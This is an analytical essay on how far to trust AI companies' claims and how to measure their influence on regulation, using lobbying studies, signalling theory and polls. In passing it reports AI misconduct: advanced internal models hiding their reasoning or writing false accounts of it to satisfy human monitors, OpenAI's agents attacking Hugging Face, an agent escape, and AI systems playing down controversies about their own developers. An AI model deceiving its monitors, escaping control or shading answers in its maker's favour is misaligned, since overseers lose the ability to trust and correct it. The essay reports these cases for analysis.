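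The total of 249 also depends on a broad idea of capture. An annotator could record a mechanism without any evidence that a rule had changed or that the public was worse off. One mechanism, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules, so a company that correctly pointed out a badly drafted rule could be counted. Elusion of law includes plain lawbreaking, but a company that ignores copyright law may do serious harm without influencing anyone who makes or enforces the rules. The method assumes that all these activities contribute to capture, which a sceptic would want the study to prove.

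The categories were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article separately, and their labels matched exactly for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had no label in common. One annotator thought that a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence startup was economic coercion of the German government, and the other did not. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and in this case dropped the label. This is a reasonable procedure, but another team might arrive at a rather different total.

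The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency needs other evidence. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for and a record of which arguments reach the public most often.

### Companies and other witnesses in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied agenda-setting in the public record of six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach coded passages of one to six lines for recurring ideas and found three that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies serve American values.

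Senators repeated some of the claims with more confidence. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that such talk makes the present harms of AI seem worth accepting for the sake of future benefits.

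Proposals to slow AI down received less support. Two academic witnesses at the second hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Senator Blumenthal acknowledged that experts had asked for one but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." This fits Leach's view that belief in AI's inevitability narrows what lawmakers will consider. Blumenthal may also have made a practical judgment, since he compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

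Leach's evidence that senators took these ideas from companies is weaker. One example pairs Nvidia's William Dally, who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same metaphor. The metaphor is a cliché, and Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony because he spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. People outside the companies also promised great benefits. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

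The balance of witnesses is also less lopsided than Leach suggests. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Leach classes eight of them as tech industry and three more as a mixture of tech industry and academia or ethics research, so the industry's share is at most 11 of 21, or about half. The last hearing featured former insiders, including a former member of OpenAI's technical staff.

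Leach does not count how often each group of witnesses made each claim, so the study cannot show that senators adopted companies' ideas more readily than anyone else's. Leach also treats industry testimony as more uniform than it was. He writes that Altman was unwilling to consider regulation to slow AI development, yet at the same hearing Altman suggested a licensing agency, which could have slowed it.

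### What companies tell federal agencies

US agencies normally have to publish proposed rules and consider written comments from the public. Some scholars worry that companies use this process for information capture, submitting so much technical material that officials come to depend on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by counting the evidence that different commenters cite.

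The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing comments under two pages, mass mailings and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract citations and tested it against hand-annotated comments, where it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false citations. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

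Businesses cited less than every other type of organisation, though more than individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies gave more than twice as many citations as businesses, and trade associations gave 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Companies do not seem to be overwhelming officials with technical evidence through citations in public comments.

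Companies did not stand out for citing their own work. More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Civil society groups, universities and trade associations, as well as businesses, were among the 38 commenters who made 55% of these citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The researchers present this difference only as a lead for further study.

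Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as "issue advocates", narrowing the choices available to officials, and that civil society groups act as "honest brokers", widening them. Citation counts cannot support that conclusion. An advocacy group can cite fifty sources that all favour the same policy, and Tran and colleagues say that civil society groups seem to draw on "whatever sources support their position". A company can also offer valuable evidence from its own engineers without citing anything.

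The category of businesses is also too broad to reveal much about frontier developers. Its averages would combine Anthropic and OpenAI with hundreds of companies that only use AI or sell to those that do. Companies may also divide the work with their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. An agency might then receive a short, informal letter from a company and a detailed legal argument from the association it funds.

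### Why influence on a rule is hard to prove

Interviews, news reports, testimony and comments describe what companies try to do or how others see it. To show that a company changed a rule, a researcher also needs evidence of what the rule would have said without the company's influence, and none of the four studies has it. Tran and colleagues could not test for an effect because many of the proposals in their sample had not led to a regulation.

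A match between a company's request and a law's final text is not enough to show that the company influenced the law, since lawmakers may have had their own reasons. When California's legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluation from SB 53, for example, they may have been giving in to developers' lobbying, or they may have wanted a bill that Governor Newsom would sign, given his veto of SB 1047.

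In research on other US regulation, early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence, while later studies with more data found that they did, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. A study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment had not changed the rule's binding text. A researcher who counted these citations as signs of influence would therefore badly overestimate it. Love thinks that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

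A more convincing study would follow a law or code through its successive drafts:

1. Collect every draft, along with everything that companies, governments and civil society groups submitted between one draft and the next.
2. Break the submissions into specific requests, such as deleting a duty or raising a threshold.
3. Have coders who do not know who made each request decide whether the next draft granted it. They should record refusals and changes that nobody had asked for as well.
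4. Compare how often each group succeeded on similar provisions, taking into account who else wanted the same change.
5. Use meeting records, internal documents and interviews to find out why the drafters made the changes.

The fourth step can overturn the result. In an invented example, companies and civil society groups each make 50 requests. The drafters grant 20 of the companies' requests (40%) and 10 of civil society's (20%), so companies seem twice as successful. But if a powerful government backed 25 of the companies' requests and the drafters granted 15 of those, they granted only 5 of the other 25, or 20%, the same rate as civil society's. The drafters may have been responding to the government. The companies may still have had some influence if they persuaded the government to support them, but only the fifth step could show whether they did.

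Even this design would miss influence that comes before the first draft. If a company persuaded officials not to propose a licence, for example, researchers would find no deleted clause. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought this early stage might matter most because it settles the basic shape of a law.

### Evidence from the European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI would suit a study of industry influence. The code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* reports that the final version appeared on 10 July 2025 after three drafts. A researcher could therefore compare four texts.

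Some of the companies' requests are also available. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the AI Act Code of Practice "regulatory overreach". Another lobbying paper on the same draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is in the German parliament's public lobby register and warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Both papers predate the third draft, so a researcher could check whether it kept the provisions they criticized.

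Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated how the EU's AI Code of Practice was drafted. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports their finding that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the code. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies said to have had privileged access to the drafting process, which had over 1,000 participants. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the European Commission gave a few leading US companies special access near the end of the process.

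The AI Accountability Lab says that the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. This and the reports that companies had special access make company influence plausible. But Kroet reports that the US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code, and that pressure may also explain the changes. Access gave companies an opportunity to change the text, but a researcher would still have to connect particular changes to what the companies asked for.

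Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made a more direct comparison in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), which set the wording of the Digital Omnibus beside companies' lobbying papers. The Digital Omnibus is a Commission proposal of November 2025 to loosen the AI Act and the EU's privacy laws. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026), seven of the eight major changes the two groups traced closely matched the positions of technology companies and their associations.

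Some of the Omnibus proposals closely match what lobbyists requested. Under the AI Act, a provider that decides its system is not high-risk after all must still list it in a public database. The trade association Dot Europe asked the Commission to drop this duty, and the Omnibus would delete it. Other proposals match the requests more loosely. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering took disproportionate effort, whereas the Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right to make such requests. The German government had also lobbied for that change.

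One change in the Omnibus would directly affect who may train models by allowing developers to train AI on personal data without first getting consent, as long as people could opt out. The groups say nearly every technology company and association had lobbied for this. In the submission they quote, CCIA, another trade association, also mentions a non-binding opinion on this by European data protection regulators, so the Commission may have taken the idea partly from the regulators.

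The groups compared requests with only one proposal and did not systematically count those the Commission refused, though their own quotations show that there were some. Meta wanted to pause the whole AI Act, but the Commission proposed to delay only part of it, by almost a year and a half. The trade association DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems and got much less. Without a full count of refusals, or a similar check on what civil society asked for, nobody can tell whether companies did unusually well. The groups do consider rival explanations in places. For example, they attribute the weaker rules on automated decisions mainly to insurers.

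Internal documents can provide evidence that a comparison of texts lacks. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a court document in which Google said that, working with other companies, it had "been successful in slowing down and delaying" an earlier EU privacy law. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their achievements to their employers, so researchers should check such a claim against the drafters' records. The claim is still much stronger evidence than similar wording, because the company itself states its aim and says it succeeded.

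## How to weigh a claim made by a party with a stake in it

Outsiders seldom learn how much a company influenced a rule, but they still have to decide how far to trust the company's claims about AI. A financial motive may lead a company to make a claim whether or not it is true. In that case the claim is weak evidence, though the motive does not make it false.

### How far a statement should change someone's mind

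The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A reader can use the ratio to update a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4, and the developer then warns that it is. If the developer would give this warning with probability 0.9 when the model is dangerous and 0.6 when it is not, the warning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the reader's estimate to about 27%. If the second probability is only 0.1, the same warning multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the estimate to about 69%.

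The same sum works for reassurances. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the company does | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief in the danger, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, and would often do so anyway | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Warns, and seldom raises false alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Reassures, as it nearly always does | 0.8 | 0.95 | 17% |
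| Reassures, but would usually admit a danger | 0.1 | 0.95 | 3% |
| Declines to reassure, though it nearly always does | 0.2 | 0.05 | 50% |

A company that nearly always reassures the public tells it very little by doing so again, but its silence would be alarming.

If a critic shows that a company profits from its warnings, that is a reason to raise the probability that the company would warn even if the danger were not real. At worst, the company is equally likely to warn either way, so the ratio falls to 1 and the reader stays at 20%. To count the warning as evidence against the danger, the critic would have to show that the company is less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it is not.

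In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the critic's argument by calling the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). Anyone who learns that a model is dangerous in this way also learns that it is very capable.

Ding's mathematical model suggests that a warning can also hurt the laboratory that gives it. In the model, a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a danger can publish it or stay silent. A warning helps defenders fix the problem, but a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up its research. Laboratories with advanced projects lose most from this, so they stay silent more often. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, its warnings reduce the overall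 risk even after allowing for the faster race. Ding finds that this reduction may no longer be guaranteed when the laboratory gets other rewards for warning. Favourable publicity would be such a reward, so Altman's charge matters even if everything in Anthropic's warning was true.

Similar warnings from several companies add less evidence than they seem to. If each warning were 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, three independent warnings would raise a reader's belief in the claim from 20% to about 46%. But Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's September essay within an hour, so his agreement was hardly independent.

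### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker who wants something slightly different. In the model, the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. The listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

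Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The government wants its response to match the danger, while a company wants a response 10 points stronger. The company cannot credibly report the exact level, because it would gain by exaggerating and the government knows this. It can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 30. The government responds to "low" with 15 and to "high" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 30, the company wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At lower levels of danger it prefers 15, and at higher levels it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the danger is on.

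If the company instead wants a response 10 points weaker than the government does, the dividing line moves to 70, and a report of "low" covers dangers from trivial to severe. If the company wants a response at least 25 points stronger or weaker than the government does, nothing it says is informative.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while talk is worthless if every gain for one is a loss for the other. AI companies are somewhere in between, because their executives would also suffer in a catastrophe but may lose money from a rule that prevents one.

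The theory fits AI companies imperfectly, because it assumes that the listener knows how the speaker's interests differ from their own. Outsiders often don't know even whether a pause would raise or lower a leading developer's profits, since that depends on what its rivals do. Company statements can also carry legal risk. California's SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and shareholders can sue a listed company that deceives them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable evidence as two ends of a continuum. A forecast that AI will escape human control is close to cheap talk, while a test that outsiders can repeat is close to verifiable evidence.

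### Costly signals

A party's actions can reveal information that its statements cannot. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagines an employer who cannot tell which applicants are more productive. The less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and the more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the others 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the others 0.75, so only the more productive workers gain by it, and the employer can use education to tell the groups apart.

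A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they get no education. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and gains 0.25 overall. Education therefore separates the two groups, although in this example it makes nobody more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also work, because everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

Expense alone therefore does not make a signal credible. The net cost must also be higher for people who lack the quality the signal is supposed to show. Suppose a delay in training costs any developer $150 million in profit and earns it goodwill worth $100 million. A developer that does not believe in the danger would lose $50 million by waiting, so it carries on. One that values the extra safety at $80 million would come out $30 million ahead, so it waits. But if the goodwill were worth $200 million,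 both would wait, and the delay would not be evidence of what either believes. This is one difficulty in interpreting Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026, which it announced in the month its shares began trading.

Withholding a model from the public can also cost a developer less than it appears to. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to sell a model it called Model 2, but that its staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. The company gave up possible sales but still got much of the model's commercial value.

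Two of Spence's assumptions fail badly for AI. He assumes that job applicants are so numerous, and apply so rarely, that they have no reason to build a reputation. The few frontier developers address the same officials year after year, so a developer may accept a loss now to be believed later. Spence also assumes that employers discover how productive each worker is and correct any mistaken beliefs. The public may never be able to correct its beliefs this way, because if precautions prevent a disaster, nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have happened.

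### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

A promise demands little of the party making it until the time comes to keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)*, which examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, distinguishes costly signals from foreclosure guarantees, which make it difficult or impossible to break a promise later. A company's voluntary safety policy is not a foreclosure guarantee, because the company can rewrite it.

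Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The first version, published in September 2023, had promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the stricter recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The reason Anthropic gives is that a careful developer has to stay at the frontier.

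Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed political resistance to regulation and the uncertainty of its own tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high.

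A company that cared only about profit would drop a pledge to pause when keeping it might become expensive, but so might a company that sincerely believed careful developers must stay at the frontier. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge therefore does little to show which motive it had. It does show that the pledge was weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than many people had thought.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the pledge to pause always had an escape clause. In 2023, the clause covered only an extreme emergency involving a reckless competitor. The policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, but they regret losing the possibility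 because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk and still justifies releasing the model would attract much less attention.

They nevertheless came to think the change might be reasonable. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised a risk report every three to six months, and stopped implying that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did. The old pledge had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. A promise that requires sacrifice can be a strong signal and still discourage honesty about the facts that would trigger it.

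According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But outsiders could rely on the old promise only as far as it bound the company. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to the policy's version history.

### When opponents reveal the truth

Courts hear both sides of a case partly so that each can expose what the other hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies when this works for information the listener can verify.

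A listener who is suspicious enough may not need to hear from a second party. Suppose everyone knows that a company has run a safety test, which can have a good, middling or bad result. A company with a good result publishes it. The public then assumes that a silent company has a middling or bad result, so a company with a middling result publishes too, and the public takes silence to mean a bad result. This reasoning fails if the public does not know whether the test exists or what the company wants people to believe.

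Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between speakers can make up for a listener's ignorance if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a related condition from Milgrom and Roberts's work, that at least one speaker must want the truth known, whatever it is.

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about export controls and about how fast AI should advance, but they cannot check all of each other's claims. Nvidia cannot expose the results of an Anthropic test it has never seen. No developer would want to publicise a fact that embarrassed all of them, such as evidence that their shared testing methods were unreliable. Neither company can verify a forecast about models that do not yet exist.

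A newer model, in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), shows that adding a second speaker can leave the listener worse informed overall, even if the two speakers want opposite things. The speakers hold different pieces of evidence and can hide them but not lie. When disclosure is costly, each speaker discloses less if there is another, because they expect the other's evidence to move the listener towards the truth anyway and so have less to gain from disclosing. When hiding evidence is costly instead, the effect reverses and another speaker always helps.

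This is an argument for fines and whistleblower protections, which make hiding evidence riskier. SB 53 includes both. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision (2026)* reaches a more optimistic result, that competition never leaves the listener worse off when disclosure is free. Disclosure is not free for AI companies, since disclosing a test may help competitors or attackers.

### Employees and campaigners as witnesses

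Employees have inside information that a company's opponents usually lack. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

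Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is good public evidence that the models are very capable. The claim that the companies cannot control them depends more on the anonymous sources, though the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports it. Employees who own shares would lose money if training stopped, which makes their warnings more credible. But calling a company's models too powerful to release also flatters the company, and anonymous sources do not risk their reputations.

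The number of sources is weak evidence of how common these fears are. If two companies had 8,000 employees between them and only 1% were this worried, a reporter could still find 80 people to interview.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave his name when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He says many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. If Coxon is right, Anthropic's executives understate their fears in public, though some people suspect them of exaggerating.

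eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, but feared that competition might eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks. Someone who only wanted to damage a former employer would probably not have defended its current conduct. Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Senior staff may know more, but many may also have joined Anthropic because they were already worried.

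David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job gave him a close view of how the company assessed its models. But "broken" is a judgment about how people work, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which warnings, if any, managers ignored.

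Resigning usually costs an employee more than giving an anonymous interview, since it means giving up a salary and perhaps shares. But resigning can also bring attention, a new career or the satisfaction of settling a grievance. The public hears mainly from people who leave in alarm, not from those who leave for better pay or stay because they are content.

One alarmed resignation is weak evidence of danger, even if the person is completely honest. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, each has a 1% chance of resigning in alarm this year if the danger is real and a 0.3% chance if it is not. At least one such resignation is almost certain if the danger is real and about 95% likely if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05. The number of resignations would be more informative, since the company should expect about ten if the danger is real and three if it is not.

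Employees at AI companies were already alarmed when models were much weaker. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found serious concern among staff at leading companies. Those employees may have foreseen the present problems, or AI companies may always employ some people who expect disaster. The specific new observations in the Axios report, such as models that hide their reasoning, are better evidence than the employees' alarm.

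AI safety campaigners have interests too. They need donations and attention, and a group founded to prevent extinction would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be small. According to eWeek, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 safety index, and gave both a D+ for existential safety. The institute has a reason to grade the whole industry harshly, but less reason to favour one company over another, so its ranking is probably more reliable than its grades.

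### Five tests

The theory and its limits suggest five things to check about a claim:

1. **Does the speaker bear a cost?** The cost should be one that a speaker who did not believe the claim would avoid.
2. **Would the rule bind the speaker?** A company risks more by asking for a rule that covers its own models than by asking for one that covers only its competitors. Opposing a rule that would bind the company is weak evidence, because most companies would do so.
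3. **Did the position hold when the speaker's market position changed?** If a company's warnings appear only when they would help its business, they are probably not a response to the danger.
4. **Do private statements match public ones?** Companies speak to several audiences. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies assuring investors of fast growth while assuring governments that their models were safe.
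5. **Do people without the stake agree?** They should have their own evidence and not simply repeat what the company told them.

The table applies these tests to one main claim by each company.

| Speaker and claim | Bears a cost? | Would the rule bind it? | Held as its market position changed? | Private matches public? | Do people without the stake agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: frontier models need outside limits | Partly. Lost Pentagon business (early 2026); delayed training (November 2026); but dropped its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Yes, under its June and November 2026 proposals | Its warnings did. Its remedies grew stricter between 2024 and 2026 | Mixed. More fear in private, according to Coxon (September 2026); a weak draft bill (October 2026) | Largely on cyberattacks (2026); less clearly on biology |
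| OpenAI: developers need shared safeguards | Partly. Slowed a release (August 2026); paused training after an agent escaped (September 2026) | Unclear. Its November 2026 memo specifies no threshold or enforcer | No. Wanted licences in 2023, rules that would not slow it down in 2025, and limits in 2026 | Doubtful. Executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings before the summer 2026 attacks | As for Anthropic |
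| Meta: governments should not broadly restrict open weights | None known. Signing the July 2026 letter was cheap | Yes, so its opposition is unsurprising | Not clearly tested. An alliance it belongs to sought exemptions in 2024 | Little to compare. A confidential paper attacked the EU's draft code (before July 2025) | Divided. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports it on cyber defence, not biology |
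| Nvidia: the US should allow chip sales abroad | None known. Sales would raise its profits | Yes, so its opposition to export controls is unsurprising | Not clearly tested | Unknown | Divided. The US allowed some sales to China (early 2026), but senators from both parties raised concerns (December 2026) |
| Andreessen Horowitz: state AI laws harm innovation | Not a revealing one. Its election spending (2025–26) could pay for itself | Mostly indirectly, through companies it invests in | Not clearly tested | Doubtful. Many ads from the network it funds did not mention AI (2026) | Little support from CSIS, which found that state frontier laws differ mostly in degree |

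Anthropic does best on the second test. Its strongest evidence on the first, besides the delay, concerns a different subject. The US Defense Department stopped using Claude after Anthropic refused some of the department's terms, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). This shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business for a principle. It also supports the company's argument that a competitor may step in when one developer holds back.

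OpenAI sometimes accepts setbacks that Anthropic does not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, while Anthropic said its own most capable models did not require a pause if it followed its safeguards. The setback was limited, since OpenAI said on 1 September that it would soon release Astra widely and restrict its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

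On the third test, saanyaojha's newsletter essay *Dario's Treebeard Problem* argues that Amodei is hard to dismiss because he gave the same warnings when OpenAI was clearly ahead, as Anthropic caught up, and after Anthropic took the lead. The warnings did stay the same, but his remedies became stricter. Amodei attributes this to more capable models, which is plausible, but by June 2026 Anthropic also had a larger lead to protect.

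Companies that oppose limits do poorly on several tests partly because they have had few chances to do well. Nvidia could pass the first test by supporting a control that reduced its sales, or by publishing evidence that its chips had helped a foreign military. An outsider should therefore treat these companies' claims as mostly untested and examine the arguments for them directly.

The companies that talk most about safety don't always keep their promises best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* scored 16 companies on the promises they made in 2023 and gave overall scores from 13.3% to 83.3%. On researching risks to society, OpenAI and Meta both scored 75%, Anthropic 50% and Nvidia 25%. The study recommends tailoring such commitments to each company's role, which may matter for a chipmaker like Nvidia.

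The fifth test is hard to apply because few experts are completely disinterested. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)* found that most of the researchers it interviewed saw serious risks in AI that does AI research. In 18 interviews, researchers feared that such AI would amplify other risks. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself. Academics may also want funding or attention, but most would not profit from a licence that kept startups out of the market.

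Finke and Casper (2026) found in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down controversies about their own developers more than other controversies. So a reader who asks Claude about Anthropic or ChatGPT about OpenAI should check the answer against other sources.

### Why sincerity is not enough

Passing these tests can show that a speaker probably means what they say, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. Suppose an entirely honest executive would warn about 90% of dangerous models, but also about 40% of harmless ones. A warning is then 2.25 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises a reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to only 36%. More proof of honesty would not raise it further. The reader would need evidence about the executive's judgment, such as a record of earlier forecasts, or about the model itself.

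Coxon's statement that the warnings are not a marketing stunt therefore answers only the charge of dishonesty. Critics who argue from motive also leave open whether the warnings are true. *Humanity in the Age of AI (2025)* cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the view that talk of an AI takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic power. Even if such talk does divert attention, a takeover could still happen. The article's comparison of such predictions with events from 2023 to 2025 bears more directly on whether they are true.

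Two sincere people may also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree (2025)* analyses a dispute between Eliezer, who describes how an AI could improve itself and kill everyone, and Marc, apparently Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. It traces their dispute to disagreement over whether arguments for extinction risk make testable claims and whether those arguments are internally consistent. Proving that Marc had money at stake would not settle either question.

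A true warning can also come with a bad policy. Suppose a reader accepts the 36% estimate, and the danger, if real, would cause $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $36 billion. A licence that prevented 5% of that would save $1.8 billion and would not be worth having if it cost society $3 billion in delayed products and weaker competition. A testing rule that prevented 20% would save $7.2 billion and would be worth the same cost, even if the company that proposed it cared only about its profits.

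## How lawmakers, the public and outside evaluators judge the companies

Most voters judge the AI industry as a whole when deciding whether to believe a company, and many lawmakers start by asking who would profit from a rule. Hardly anyone estimates how much more likely a company would be to make a claim if it were true than if it were false. Voters and lawmakers would both like to rely on outside evaluators, but critics say the evaluators are too close to the companies.

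### Polls in the autumn of 2026

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies and want more regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey in which 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar majorities.

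| Pollster | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support; 9% oppose |
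| Navigator | 1–5 October; national survey | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more; 12% less |
| USC | October; 2,980 Americans | Whether the government does enough to regulate AI | 76% too little |

Quinnipiac's question about standards is the toughest test of public support because it mentions a drawback, slower development. But people may accept that more readily than higher prices or lost jobs, which the question left out.

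Many people also distrust those who would write the rules. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry.

Many people distrust the companies but still take the danger seriously. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 47% must hold both views. They may have based their opinion of the danger on evidence other than what the companies say, such as the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents.

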